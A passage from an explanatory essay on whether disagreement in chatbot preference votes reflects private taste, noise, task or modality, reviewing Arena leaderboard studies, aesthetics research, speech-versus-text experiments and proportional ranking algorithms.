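A *split-half* test would measure the noise directly by dividing one user's votes at random into two halves, ranking the models in each, and correlating the two rankings. If the correlation is r, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full set of votes as 2r/(1 + r), and the noise ceiling is the square root of this. In the illustration, a user with 25 votes would have an r of about 0.10, which gives a reliability of 0.20/1.10, or 0.18, and a ceiling of 0.43, as before.

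*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) applies the method to opinion surveys, with 1,000 random splits of the respondents. When the researchers ranked questions by how much answers differed with ideology, the rankings from two halves of the sample correlated at 0.35. One language model's predictions correlated with a half-sample at 0.47, higher than the other half did. This is possible because a prediction contains no sampling noise of its own. Treating 0.35 as a measure of how much the two halves really disagreed would therefore be misleading.

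Nobody seems to have published a split-half test for the 115 Arena users. If each user's rankings agreed well between halves but poorly with the leaderboard, their differences from the leaderboard would be real, though they could come from either taste or task.

To isolate taste, we need the same person to judge the same answers again. Arena's data can't provide this because, as *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes, people judge each of its prompts only once. A small experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer drew on stored personal information and the other didn't. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time:

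| First judgment | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

If all the pairs were equally difficult and the two judgments independent, 68% agreement would mean that a single vote matches the person's usual preference about 80% of the time. Two people with identical tastes would then also disagree on about a third of the pairs. The sample is tiny and the choices were unusual, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring a person's taste from one vote.

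Scores on a scale aren't necessarily steadier. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined PRISM, a dataset in which people rated models' answers out of 100. They found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored nearly identical exchanges, and 20% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points. One person saw a model reply to "Hello" with a standard greeting on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

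Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 such inconsistencies in which the prompt and answer were identical. They judged that 57% were non-attitudes, where people give a rating without having a real preference, and 32% were preferences formed on the spot. For instance, someone may judge an answer about a celebrity to be balanced or evasive depending on what comes to mind at the time. The percentages cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are overall. Still, they support the paper's advice to check that people have stable preferences before personalising to them.

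Consistency isn't enough to show that a user's judgments reflect taste. If one user always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will judge consistently, but they may disagree more about the word than about the responses they are judging.

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) suggests that comparing individual users' rankings might be a way to find apathetic Arena voters, who click without reading. So one study treats a ranking that disagrees with everyone else's as a sign of personal taste, while this one treats it as a sign of carelessness. Without repeat votes, there is no good way to tell which it is.

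### Votes that cancel

A larger study starts from votes instead of users. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties from Arena, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They report that nearly two thirds of the decisive votes cancel, meaning that for each of these votes there is an opposite vote on the same two models. (The abstract has "nearly two-thirds" and the introduction 72.28%.)

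When contests are close, many votes cancel even if all users have the same tastes. If one model wins a share s of the votes against another, with s at least one half, the share that cancels is 2 × (1 − s). For example, if every user has the same 55% chance of preferring the stronger model, 90% of the votes cancel. A figure of 72% corresponds to an average split of 64 to 36. With an average of 67 votes per pair of models, random voting would produce a figure of about 90%, so the real votes are considerably more consistent than chance.

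Arena's sampling adds to the cancellation because the site more often matches models of similar rank, which are the ones it needs to tell apart, and votes on close matches cancel most. Moondra and colleagues mention this sampling when discussing their finding that the global ranking gives the actual winner a probability of 70% or more for only about a tenth of votes. A model needs a lead of roughly 147 points on the chess scale to be a 70% favourite, so a site that favours close matches will produce few such predictions.

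Votes also conflict because they usually concern different prompts and answers. At a 64 to 36 split, two random votes on the same pair of models agree about 54% of the time, or somewhat more if some pairs are lopsided. People agree much more often when they judge the same answers. In *VisionArena* (2024), a study of conversations about images, three doctoral students judged 100 of the site's comparisons. Excluding ties, they agreed with one another 77% of the time and with the original users 72% of the time. This is only a rough comparison because the models and prompts were different, but it suggests that much of the cancellation between votes has little to do with taste.

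Moondra and colleagues also describe the top 50 models as statistically indistinguishable, because the first would beat the fiftieth only 53% of the time. The 53% figure comes from an error in converting scores to probabilities. By the paper's definition of the scale, a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, so the 50-point gap between these two models gives the first a 57% chance of winning. Even if the figure were 53%, enough votes would reliably distinguish it from 50%.

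### Language groups

Moondra and colleagues claim that votes conflict less when they are grouped by language. They fitted 388 Bradley–Terry rankings to groups defined by language, language family, task, or a combination of these, leaving out groups with fewer than 50 votes. Within language groups, the gap between the best and worst models' scores grew by two orders of magnitude, and the rankings predicted the group's votes far more confidently. The five models that led the global ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average across language families. Grok-4, one of the five, ranked last of 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

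Some of this is probably the same breakdown that affected the individual users. Linking 52 models through comparisons takes at least 51 votes, so a group with 50 votes can't link them all, and many models in such a group will have won or lost every vote. Their estimated strengths then diverge towards infinity, which makes the spread enormous. Even if the global ranking spanned only 50 points, a hundredfold increase would make 5,000, which implies odds of about three trillion to one between the best and the worst model. Fifty votes are too few to establish such odds, and no group of people agrees that strongly about chatbots.

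The confident predictions have a similar weakness, since Moondra and colleagues tested each group's ranking on the same votes that they used to produce it. A fit with nearly as many adjustable strengths as votes will match those votes well even if the group has no shared opinion. A fair test would predict votes left out of the fit.

The paper does compare the language groups with random groups of votes, whose rankings had much smaller spreads. This is its best evidence that language matters, but it is convincing only to the extent that the random groups were as small as the language groups. Group size could also explain why grouping by task alone made little difference. The votes fall into only 10 task categories but 116 languages, so the task groups are much larger, and larger groups have smaller spreads for purely statistical reasons.

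Missing comparisons also make rankings less reliable. On Italian creative writing prompts, voters preferred one Llama model to a GPT model and OpenAI's o3 to an Amazon model, but nobody compared a model from the first pair with one from the second. The fit still ranks all four together. Grok-4's last place might have a similar cause, since it was the third newest of the 52 models and had had little time to collect votes in less common languages.

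Language still seems to matter. A model can rank in the top few in one of the site's 15 most common languages and well down the list in another, and small samples are less of a problem for these languages than for the rest. It is harder to tell what these differences mean.

Moondra and colleagues describe the votes as a mixture of "coherent but conflicting subpopulations", which suggests that speakers of different languages want different things. But models also vary in how well they write each language. If a model makes grammatical mistakes in Thai, Thai users will rank it low, and so would anyone else who reads Thai. In that case, language is part of the task, because the models differ in competence while users share the same tastes. The paper's conclusion partly supports this reading when it calls language the driving factor in the models' performance.

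One could separate the two explanations by asking bilingual people to vote in both of their languages. If their rankings of the models changed with the language of the prompt, competence would be the likely cause. If speakers of different languages still disagreed when they judged the same answers in a shared language, that would point to taste. Arena's data allow neither test because they don't identify the voters. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't distinguish differences between users from noise within one user's votes. They treat each vote as coming from a separate user.

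Whichever explanation is right, a site can publish a ranking for each language, because the language and topic are both visible in the prompt. Moondra and colleagues build small portfolios of rankings to cover most voters. But language can't explain the disagreement among the 115 users, because all their prompts were in English.

### Age, ethnicity and politics

Larger groups of known people avoid many of these difficulties. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, which supplies paid research participants. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then chose an overall winner. The study covered 28 models and 22 demographic groups, with between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per group. Each model therefore appeared well over a hundred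 times in each group, so the standard error of a win rate is about 0.04, compared with 0.2 for the average Arena user in the illustration.

The researchers also fitted all the groups together rather than separately. Their statistical model gives every AI model an overall strength plus an adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation, and it keeps the adjustments small unless the votes clearly support large ones. This approach, called partial pooling, prevents extreme estimates from sparse votes and could also be applied to individual users.

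A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. The shifts were smaller for political affiliation (1.5) and ethnicity (1.3). Chance contributes to all three, especially among the lower-ranked models, whose scores were very close. But chance should affect the age figure no more than the other two, because the study has fewer age groups and so more votes in each. At least part of the larger shift with age is therefore probably real.

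Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older users and ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models.

Petrova and colleagues let participants choose their own topics, so the age differences could reflect either different tastes or different tasks. We also cannot infer much about any one person from a difference between two age groups' averages, because people of the same age can disagree widely without changing their group's ranking.

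## When disagreement grows with images, speech and video

Users in most of these studies judged text. AI systems now also answer with pictures, speech and video, and it seems plausible that people disagree more about those. This idea mixes two claims that need separate evidence: that people disagree with each other more in some modalities (kinds of output, such as text or speech), and that the same content can win in one modality and lose in another.

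Either claim can be true without the other. If everyone prefers a detailed recipe when reading and a brief one when listening, the winner changes with the modality even though all users agree, and a separate ranking for speech would solve the problem. But a separate ranking for images wouldn't help if half of all users love pictures that look like oil paintings and the other half hate them.

### Measuring shared and private taste

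Psychologists separate taste from noise by having people rate the same things twice. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) asked 95 women, most of them psychology students in Vienna, to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale twice, a week apart. The method comes from Johannes Hönekopp, who had used it to study facial attractiveness.

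The method divides the variance of the ratings into parts. An artwork that everyone rates highly adds to *shared taste*, the part of people's ratings that they have in common. If one woman rates an artwork higher than its average and her own usual generosity would predict, and does so both times, the difference counts as *private taste*, the stable part that is particular to each person. If the difference disappears in the second round, it counts as noise. For the women who rated according to their own taste, the main parts were:

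| Source of variance | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Private taste | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| General generosity | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Noise | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Private taste as a share of private and shared taste | 74% | 36% |

The last row ignores how generous each rater is, because someone who rates everything a point higher still ranks everything in the same order. Hönekopp had found private and shared taste in faces to be roughly equal, so people agree fairly well about faces in both studies, and agreement about abstract art is lower.

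The ratings of two different women correlated at only about 0.2 for art and about 0.5 for faces. On average, a woman's ratings correlated with her own a week later at 0.71 for art and 0.80 for faces, so carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement about art.

Leder and colleagues told the rest of the participants to ignore their own taste and rate each item as other people would. Private taste still made up 68% of taste for art, compared with 27% for faces. People's ideas of what others like in abstract art are also highly personal, which is a problem for any panel that judges art on behalf of an average user.

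Other studies found similar differences between kinds of image. In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018), people agreed a lot about faces and landscapes but less about paintings and architecture. They were about equally consistent with themselves in all of these domains. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018), where Vessel had his lab, suggested that most people like symmetrical faces, open views and water, but that art and buildings may matter too little to most people for tastes to converge. An earlier study by Vessel and Rubin found much more agreement about real-world images than about abstract ones. According to *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns*, they attributed this to meaning, since a beach reminds most people of similar things and an abstract pattern doesn't.

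Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, reanalysed image ratings by more than 1,500 twins. Stable differences between individuals, including how generously they rate, made up 69% of the variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. All three are still images, so the claim that people disagree more about images than about text is too vague to test unless it specifies the kind of image. Private taste also seems hard to guess from someone's background, since identical twins' ratings correlated at 0.64 on average, compared with 0.54 for unrelated people.

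Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, had the same 200 people rate 88 pictures of ordinary things and 88 everyday sounds, such as typing and boiling water, which makes the two modalities easier to compare. On average, a person's ratings correlated with the mean of everyone else's at 0.66 for the pictures and about 0.56 for the sounds. People agreed somewhat less about the sounds, although noisier ratings would also lower the correlation, and a different set of sounds might have given a different result.

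### When an added modality lowers agreement

When an AI system illustrates its answers, users judge both the text and the pictures. Whether they then agree less depends on how strongly shared and individual tastes affect their judgments of the pictures.

Suppose that a user's score for an output is the sum of a shared part and a private part. Across outputs, the shared part has variance S and the private part has variance P. Two users have only the shared part in common, so their scores have a covariance of S, and each user's scores have a variance of S + P. The correlation between the two users is therefore

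S / (S + P)

For Leder and colleagues' participants, this would be 0.26 for abstract art and 0.64 for faces if there were no noise.

The numbers in the rest of this example are invented. Text has S = 3 and P = 2, so two users' scores for text correlate at 3/5 = 0.6. Pictures have S = 1 and P = 4. If a user's score for an illustrated answer is the sum of its text and picture scores, the totals are S = 4 and P = 6, and the correlation falls to 0.4. If the added modality has S = 4 and P = 1 instead, the totals are S = 7 and P = 3, and the correlation rises to 0.7.

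This calculation assumes that ratings contain no noise, that all users give the two modalities the same weight, and that one user's private taste is independent of another's. It also assumes that a model that writes well is no more likely to draw well, and that a user who privately likes an answer's text is no more likely to like its picture.

The last assumption is doubtful. Someone who enjoys ornate prose may also enjoy ornate pictures, and one model may produce both. If a user's private reactions to the text and the picture correlate at 0.5, the private variance of the total is

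2 + 4 + 2 × 0.5 × √(2 × 4) = 8.83

and the correlation between users drops to 4/12.83, or about 0.31. To see what this means for votes, we can work out how often two users would pick the same one of two outputs. If scores are normally distributed, the chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the users:

| Output | Correlation between users | Chance of picking the same winner |
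|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.60 | 70% |
| Text plus a modality with S = 4, P = 1 | 0.70 | 75% |
| Text plus pictures with S = 1, P = 4 | 0.40 | 63% |
| The same pictures, private tastes correlated at 0.5 | 0.31 | 60% |

When the modalities are unrelated, agreement falls if the new modality has a lower ratio of S to P than the old one. The more the new modality's scores vary, the further agreement falls.

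When private tastes carry over from one modality to another, agreement can fall even if the new modality is no more divisive than the old one. Adding pictures with S = 3 and P = 2 to the text, with the same private correlation of 0.5, lowers the correlation between users from 0.6 to 0.5. But shared quality can also carry over, if the models that write best also tend to draw best. If the shared parts correlate at 0.5 too, the correlation between users is 0.6 again. In this case, pictures increase disagreement only if private tastes carry over more strongly than shared quality.

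Chen and colleagues' results bear on this only indirectly. People with unusual taste in pictures tended to have unusual taste in sounds. The correlation was 0.24 in the first experiment and 0.33 in a repeat, or 0.37 and 0.52 after correcting for noise. However, this measures how far people's tastes are from the average, not in which direction. Two people can be equally unusual and like opposite things, so the figures don't show that private tastes in pictures and sounds are correlated in the sense the example requires.

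Users may also weight the modalities differently, which can divide them even if they agree about each one. In Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Judge*, six PhD students rated videos with sound that OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 had made from the same 300 prompts. Their average scores out of 5 were:

| | Sora 2 | Veo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture quality | 4.32 | 4.49 |
| Sound quality | 4.19 | 3.98 |

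On these two scores, Sora 2 is ahead for anyone who cares equally about picture and sound, but Veo 3 is ahead for anyone who gives the picture more than about 56% of the weight. This split would not arise with silent clips, because users would have only the picture to judge.

Video prompts also tend not to specify sound. Liang and colleagues observed this in many of their prompts, and found that Sora 2 sometimes added a narrator while Veo 3 often added background music. Neither addition is wrong, so preferring one is a matter of taste. The averages don't show how much the six raters disagreed about this.

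### The same answers, read and heard

Speech allows a cleaner test of whether modality changes which answer people prefer, because a synthetic voice can read out the same text word for word. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts, each with two chatbot answers, from the PRISM dataset of rated conversations. They randomly assigned people in the United States to read the answers or listen to them. After removing people who failed an attention check, they had 48 readers and 46 listeners.

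Each person judged the answers to about 20 prompts. Everyone read the earlier part of the conversation, then read or heard the two answers one after the other and rated each on a slider from 1 to 100. Every answer received about nine ratings from readers and nine from listeners.

Broukhim and colleagues measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the answers themselves:

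variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters' generosity + remaining variance)

The top line corresponds to shared taste. The remaining variance combines private taste and noise, which can't be separated because nobody rated the same answer twice. The single-rater figure was 0.241 for text and 0.312 for speech, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.094). If anything, listeners agreed with each other more than readers did, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that people disagree more about speech.

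This is a limited test of that claim, though, because the same voice read both answers. People who choose between two speech systems also choose between voices, and personal taste could affect that choice.

A follow-up suggests that agreement depends on the voice. Broukhim and colleagues had new listeners judge 30 of the prompts in three other voices, with 15 to 17 people per voice. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.154 to 0.285 across the four voices, compared with 0.147 for text on the same prompts. Changing the voice altered agreement about as much as changing from text to speech did. Listeners also thought the voice with the lowest agreement sounded much worse than the original.

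By average rating, readers and listeners preferred the same answer for 53 of the 100 prompts, when coin tosses would give 50. This figure has to be compared with the noise ceiling, which here is how often two panels of readers would agree with each other. Without that comparison, the figure would seem to show that an answer's rating when heard is almost no help in predicting its rating when read.

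Broukhim and colleagues estimated this by splitting each panel into random halves of four or five people, apparently for 30 of the prompts. Two halves of the reading panel picked the same winner only 54% of the time, and two halves of the listening panel 56%, even though both halves judged the same answers in the same modality.

Panels of nine should agree slightly more often. The Spearman–Brown formula, assuming normally distributed preferences, predicts that two full panels would agree about 58% of the time when reading and 61% when listening. If modality made no difference, a reading panel and a listening panel would then agree on about 59 prompts out of 100, with a standard error of 5. The observed 53 is only a little more than one standard error lower. The expected agreement may really be higher than 59%, because raters seem to have agreed less on these 30 prompts than on the full set,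 but the 53% alone isn't enough to separate an effect of modality from noise.

The paper also finds that the average of nine ratings has a respectable intraclass correlation, 0.74 for text and 0.81 for speech. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because those figures cover all 200 answers and rise when raters agree that the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another. Such agreement doesn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same prompt.

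The paper has better evidence for an effect of modality in a statistical model of the gap between each rater's two scores. Switching from text to speech shifts this gap on particular prompts by more than the scatter among raters would explain (p < 0.001). The shifts have a standard deviation of about 13 points on the 100-point scale, but they go in both directions and roughly cancel out across prompts. So modality affects which answer people prefer, at least for some prompts, though the experiment is too small to tell how often it changes the winner.

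The largest shift came from a request for an interesting fact about fish. Readers preferred an answer with three facts to an answer with one, by 82 to 48, while listeners preferred the single fact by 91 to 58. In another case, an answer that recommended something to watch ran on into made-up dialogue. Readers rated it about the same as its rival, but listeners scored it 34 against the rival's 75, presumably because they couldn't skip the dialogue as readers could. Both cases are among the three most extreme out of 100, so chance has probably exaggerated the differences.

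Other results fit the idea that listeners can't skim. Longer answers got higher ratings whether people read or heard them, but the effect was about 40% larger for text. When people explained their choices, readers mentioned "detail" more often, and listeners mentioned "help" and "user" more often.

Context may matter too. The winner changed between text and speech for 68% of the 40 prompts that make sense only after the previous turn, and for 35% of the rest. Noise alone shouldn't change the winner for much more than half of the prompts, so the 68% may reflect real reversals. The evidence is weak because there are only 40 such prompts, and it is weaker still if the researchers chose this split after seeing the results.

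### Agreement on generated images, video and music

People agree well about generated images when the prompt settles the question. For *NegT2IBench* (2026), 36 people checked whether 600 images showed what the prompts had asked for, with three people per image. All three gave the same answer for 84.9% of the statements they checked. The study also reports a kappa of 0.72. Kappa adjusts for lucky agreement:

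kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), people compared an image that matched the prompt with a more stereotypical one that didn't. Kappa averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.41 to 0.87 across pairs of people.

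*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) tested how well text-only language models come up with ideas for pictures. Human raters compared images based on those ideas without seeing the text, and their kappa was 0.69, much higher than one might expect for plain preferences. In 142 of the 147 pairs with a clear winner, people preferred the image from the model that had scored higher for its text, which is evidence against the claim that modality changes the winner. However, these images came from a subset that rendered the text faithfully, which makes such a match more likely.

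Raters seem to agree less about music than about text, but the figures don't show that sound is the reason. Broukhim and colleagues list earlier figures for how often two raters agree: 60% for generated music, 63% for whether a chatbot's answer is helpful and harmless, and 73–77% for summaries of text. Music is only 3 percentage points below chatbot answers, while the two kinds of text differ by 10 to 14 points.

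There is less evidence for video. Jiang and colleagues, who ran the early arena for images, image editing and video, reviewed 303 of its votes themselves. They judged 76% to be clearly reasonable, 17% to be votes that could have gone either way, and 7% to be wrong. These figures suggest that most of the votes were sound, but they don't measure how often two users would vote the same way, and they combine all three tasks.

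The evidence that images or sound increase disagreement therefore comes mostly from psychology, and the clearest result is about abstract art. The studies of AI output don't settle the question, because their different methods could easily explain why they found different levels of agreement.

One such difference is how close the compared outputs are. Broukhim and colleagues measured how often a single rater picked the same winner as the whole panel. The rater and panel agreed on 76–78% of prompts when an AI judge found a large gap between the two answers, and on 49–52% when it found almost no gap. That range is wider than the whole range from music to summaries, even though it comes from one group of raters with one method.

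The rating method also affects how much people agree. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), people looked for visual flaws in images. When they gave each image an overall score, at least two raters were far apart on 62% of the images. When they marked the flawed regions with a brush instead, agreement reached 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The people who gave scores may have seen much the same flaws but differed over how many points to take off. Even a familiar scale can mean different things in different modalities. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, when people declared a winner, readers had rated the two answers 42 points apart on average, and listeners only 28.

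Studies also differ in what they count as agreement. Three raters who are unanimous on 85% of yes-or-no questions agree in pairs on 90% of them, so the same data can yield either number. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) compared AI researchers' image ratings with those of college students. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the aspect of the image, while kappa for the same comparison was 0.34 to 0.70. The study's main agreement figures are harder still to compare with those of other studies. Only one person judged each pair of images, so Parthasarathy and colleagues calculated agreement over all the ratings each model received, which shows whether people agree about models rather than about images.

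Few of these studies asked anyone to judge the same thing twice, so most of their figures can't separate private taste from noise. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), however, one person rated some images again after six months. The kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, lower than the kappa between different people in *NegT2IBench*. The researchers think this person had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented their subjects. If so, some of the apparent noise is a change in standards, which an evaluator trained on the person's old choices would miss.

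Agreement also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. Leder and colleagues ran pilot studies to find artworks and faces that ranged from liked to disliked, because a set of similar items would have made private taste look more important than it is. Improvements in AI models can have the same effect by making their outputs more similar in quality. While some image generators still draw hands with six fingers, S is large because everyone marks those images down. If S is 4 and P is 1, the correlation between users is 0.8. If every generator learns to draw hands correctly and S falls to 1, the correlation drops to 0.5, even though users' tastes haven't changed.

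## Rankings built to represent several groups

A site can fix some problems with a pooled ranking without knowing anything about the individual user. It can publish a separate ranking for each kind of request, which deals with differences in task. Or it can keep a single list but make sure every large group of users finds a model it likes near the top, which could in principle deal with differences in taste as well.

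### A ranking for each kind of prompt

Arena has separate leaderboards for different categories. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* lists maths, coding, creative writing, long queries and various languages among them. Arena tags each message with one or more categories, or none, and then applies its usual ranking method to the conversations with each tag.

Scores within a category are less precise because each category has fewer votes. Confidence intervals shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so if a model's score is known to within 5 points from 20,779 votes, its score in a category with a twentieth of those votes would be known to within about 22. Only 34 points separate first place from fifteenth, so that interval is too wide to distinguish most of the leading models. Narrower categories make this worse, and a category for each prompt would usually contain a single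 vote.

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by predicting the ranking instead of counting votes. Frick and colleagues trained a language model to read a prompt and return a Bradley–Terry strength for every competing model. If a(z) and b(z) are the strengths it gives models A and B for prompt z, then

P(A beats B on prompt z) = 1 / (1 + e^(b(z) − a(z)))

This is the usual formula, except that the strengths depend on the prompt. Even if nobody has asked for help with your exact letter to your landlord, the network can use votes on similar letters. It can also produce a ranking for a whole set of prompts, such as everything a company's staff asked last month.

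On Chatbot Arena data, the method was better than the averaged leaderboard at describing models' performance. Frick and colleagues also used it to build a router, which sends each prompt to the model that should do best on it. The router took first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025.

Arena has since turned routing into a product called Max. According to Arena's *Introducing Max*, it learned from more than five million votes, and a version tested anonymously scored 1500 and came first overall and in coding and maths. Max may or may not use the same network, but the idea is the same. Frick and another researcher explained it in Arena's *March 2026* (2026), arguing that routing still helps because the gaps between models are more fine-grained than an aggregate leaderboard shows. In May 2026 Arena extended Max beyond text to tasks such as web search and making or editing images.

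For questions about images, Arena's *Multimodal Max* reports that the router sent 62% of prompts to a single model and gained 12 points by sending the rest elsewhere. A 12-point lead means winning about 52 votes in 100. Arena tuned this version for speed as well as quality, so a router built only for quality might gain more. Still, matching the model to the prompt seems to bring a modest improvement once the leading models are all good.

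Frick and colleagues list personalisation among the uses of their method, and a ranking based on someone's past prompts would suit their usual requests. But the two tenants who disagree about blunt and polite letters would get the same predicted ranking, because they send the same request and the network's only input is the prompt.

### Making room for large minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues keep a single ranking and change the rule for building it. They borrow a condition called *local stability* from research on electing committees. The top k models are locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to all k of them. The idea is that a group with more than 1/k of the users should get one of the k places if its members agree on a model. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models meet this condition for every k.

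In the earlier 60/40 example (60% abcdef, 40% fedcba), the pooled ranking follows the majority, and the 40% always prefer f to everything above it:

| Top k | Models in it | Users who prefer f to all of them | Limit (1/k) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 40% | 100% | passes |
| 2 | a, b | 40% | 50% | passes |
| 3 | a, b, c | 40% | 33% | fails |
| 4 | a, b, c, d | 40% | 25% | fails |
| 5 | a, b, c, d, e | 40% | 20% | fails |

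Moving f up to third place fixes all three failures, since the top three then include everyone's favourite.

The condition allows any model to come first, because the limit for k = 1 is 100%. The order fabcde is also locally stable, even though it puts the model that most users like least in first place. A site would need another rule, such as average win rate, to choose between stable lists.

The condition doesn't guarantee a group with 10% of users a place until k = 11, which is little use to someone who only tries the top three models. It also doesn't help people who dislike the top models but disagree about what they want instead. If 40% of users are unhappy with the top three and split evenly between four alternatives, each alternative has only 10% support, so the list still meets the condition.

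A large group can also end up with just one model it likes on the list. A stronger condition, proportionality for solid coalitions, would give such a group several places in proportion to its size. However, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that no deterministic method could reliably check whether a list of k models meets this condition, even if users ranked k models at a time.

Sometimes no list can be locally stable. Suppose there are three equally large camps, and each camp prefers its own three models to the other six. A third of each camp ranks its models xyz, a third yzx and a third zxy. Any top five then includes at most one model from at least one camp. If that model is x, two thirds of the camp prefer z to x and to the other four models on the list. They make up 22% of all users, which exceeds the limit of 20%. The same argument works for y and z. So a method that works for every population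 can only guarantee approximate local stability.

### How the algorithm builds a list

Haghtalab and colleagues measure the approximation with a *stability ratio*, which is k times the largest share of users who prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. A list passes if its ratio is 1 or less. The top three in the table above have a ratio of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so they fail.

To choose k models, their algorithm works in rounds:

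1. It starts with a lottery over shortlists of about k/2 models. The lottery is fair on average, meaning that for any outside model, the share of users who prefer it to everything on a randomly drawn shortlist averages barely more than 1 in k/2.
2. It asks sampled users to compare shortlists by their favourite model in each. A user counts as satisfied with a shortlist if it is at least as good for them as roughly a quarter of the lottery's draws. The algorithm keeps the shortlist that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied, which is never much more than a quarter of them.
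3. It sets the satisfied users aside and repeats the process for the rest, adding about k/4 models, then k/8, and so on until the list is full.

We can check the guarantee with arithmetic, ignoring sampling errors. If a user is satisfied in the first round but prefers some outside model to everything on the chosen shortlist, that user must also prefer it to at least a quarter of the lottery's draws. On average, at most 2/k of users can prefer the outside model to a draw, so at most 4 × 2/k = 8/k of users are in this position.

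In the second round, the shortlist is half as long, which doubles the bound, but only a quarter of the users remain. That gives 4/k. The later rounds give 2/k, 1/k and so on, and the total is

8/k + 4/k + 2/k + … = 16/k

The stability ratio is therefore at most about 16. Sampling errors raise this limit to about 19 if the estimates are very precise and about 39 if they are rougher.

For any list of up to 16 models, 16/k is at least 100%, so the guarantee is uninformative for a top ten. It is weaker still for a complete ranking, because the algorithm builds separate lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and joins them, leaving out repeats, which multiplies the bound by up to 4. A stability ratio of 64 is informative only beyond the top 64. The theorem shows that the loss doesn't grow without limit as lists get longer, but the case for using the method on a leaderboard rests on simulations.

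Haghtalab and colleagues also tried a simpler version that adds one model at a time, each chosen for the users who are still unsatisfied. It has no comparable guarantee but did slightly better in practice.

Both versions need several votes from each person. The number grows roughly in proportion to k, because the algorithm has to find out whether each user already has a model they like. In single simulated runs with 20 models, the costs were:

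| | Users | Median comparisons per user | Most for any user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 … | 39,080 | 24 | 95 |
| One model at a time | 74,150 | 5 | 45 |

Arena has collected enough votes in total, with over nine million on text, while neither run can have used more than 3.8 million comparisons. But it has too few votes from each person, since voters averaged fewer than three each in the early data. The site would also have to choose which models each person sees next based on their earlier answers, so existing vote records would not be suitable.

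The theory also assumes that users never contradict themselves. In practice, a few chance votes could make a satisfied user look unsatisfied, or the reverse.

### A test on simulated Arena users

Because the algorithm can't run on old votes, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated voters. They took the top 20 models and the 20 largest prompt categories in a public Arena dataset, and fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to each category. Each simulated user belonged to one category and had a ranking similar to that category's.

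A number φ controls how similar. Under the Mallows model, which they used, the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs of models that it puts in the opposite order to the category's ranking. With 20 models, the chance that a user's favourite is the category's favourite is 90% for φ = 0.1, 50% for φ = 0.5 and 11% for φ = 0.9. The results were:

| Dispersion φ | Pooled Bradley–Terry ranking | Both new rankings |
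|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (low) | fails for k = 4 and 5 | pass for every k |
| 0.5 (medium) | fails for k = 5 | pass for every k |
| 0.9 (high) | passes for every k | pass for every k |

When users' tastes are widely dispersed, the pooled ranking passes the test because users no longer form large groups that want the same thing. Passing doesn't mean that they're happier with the list.

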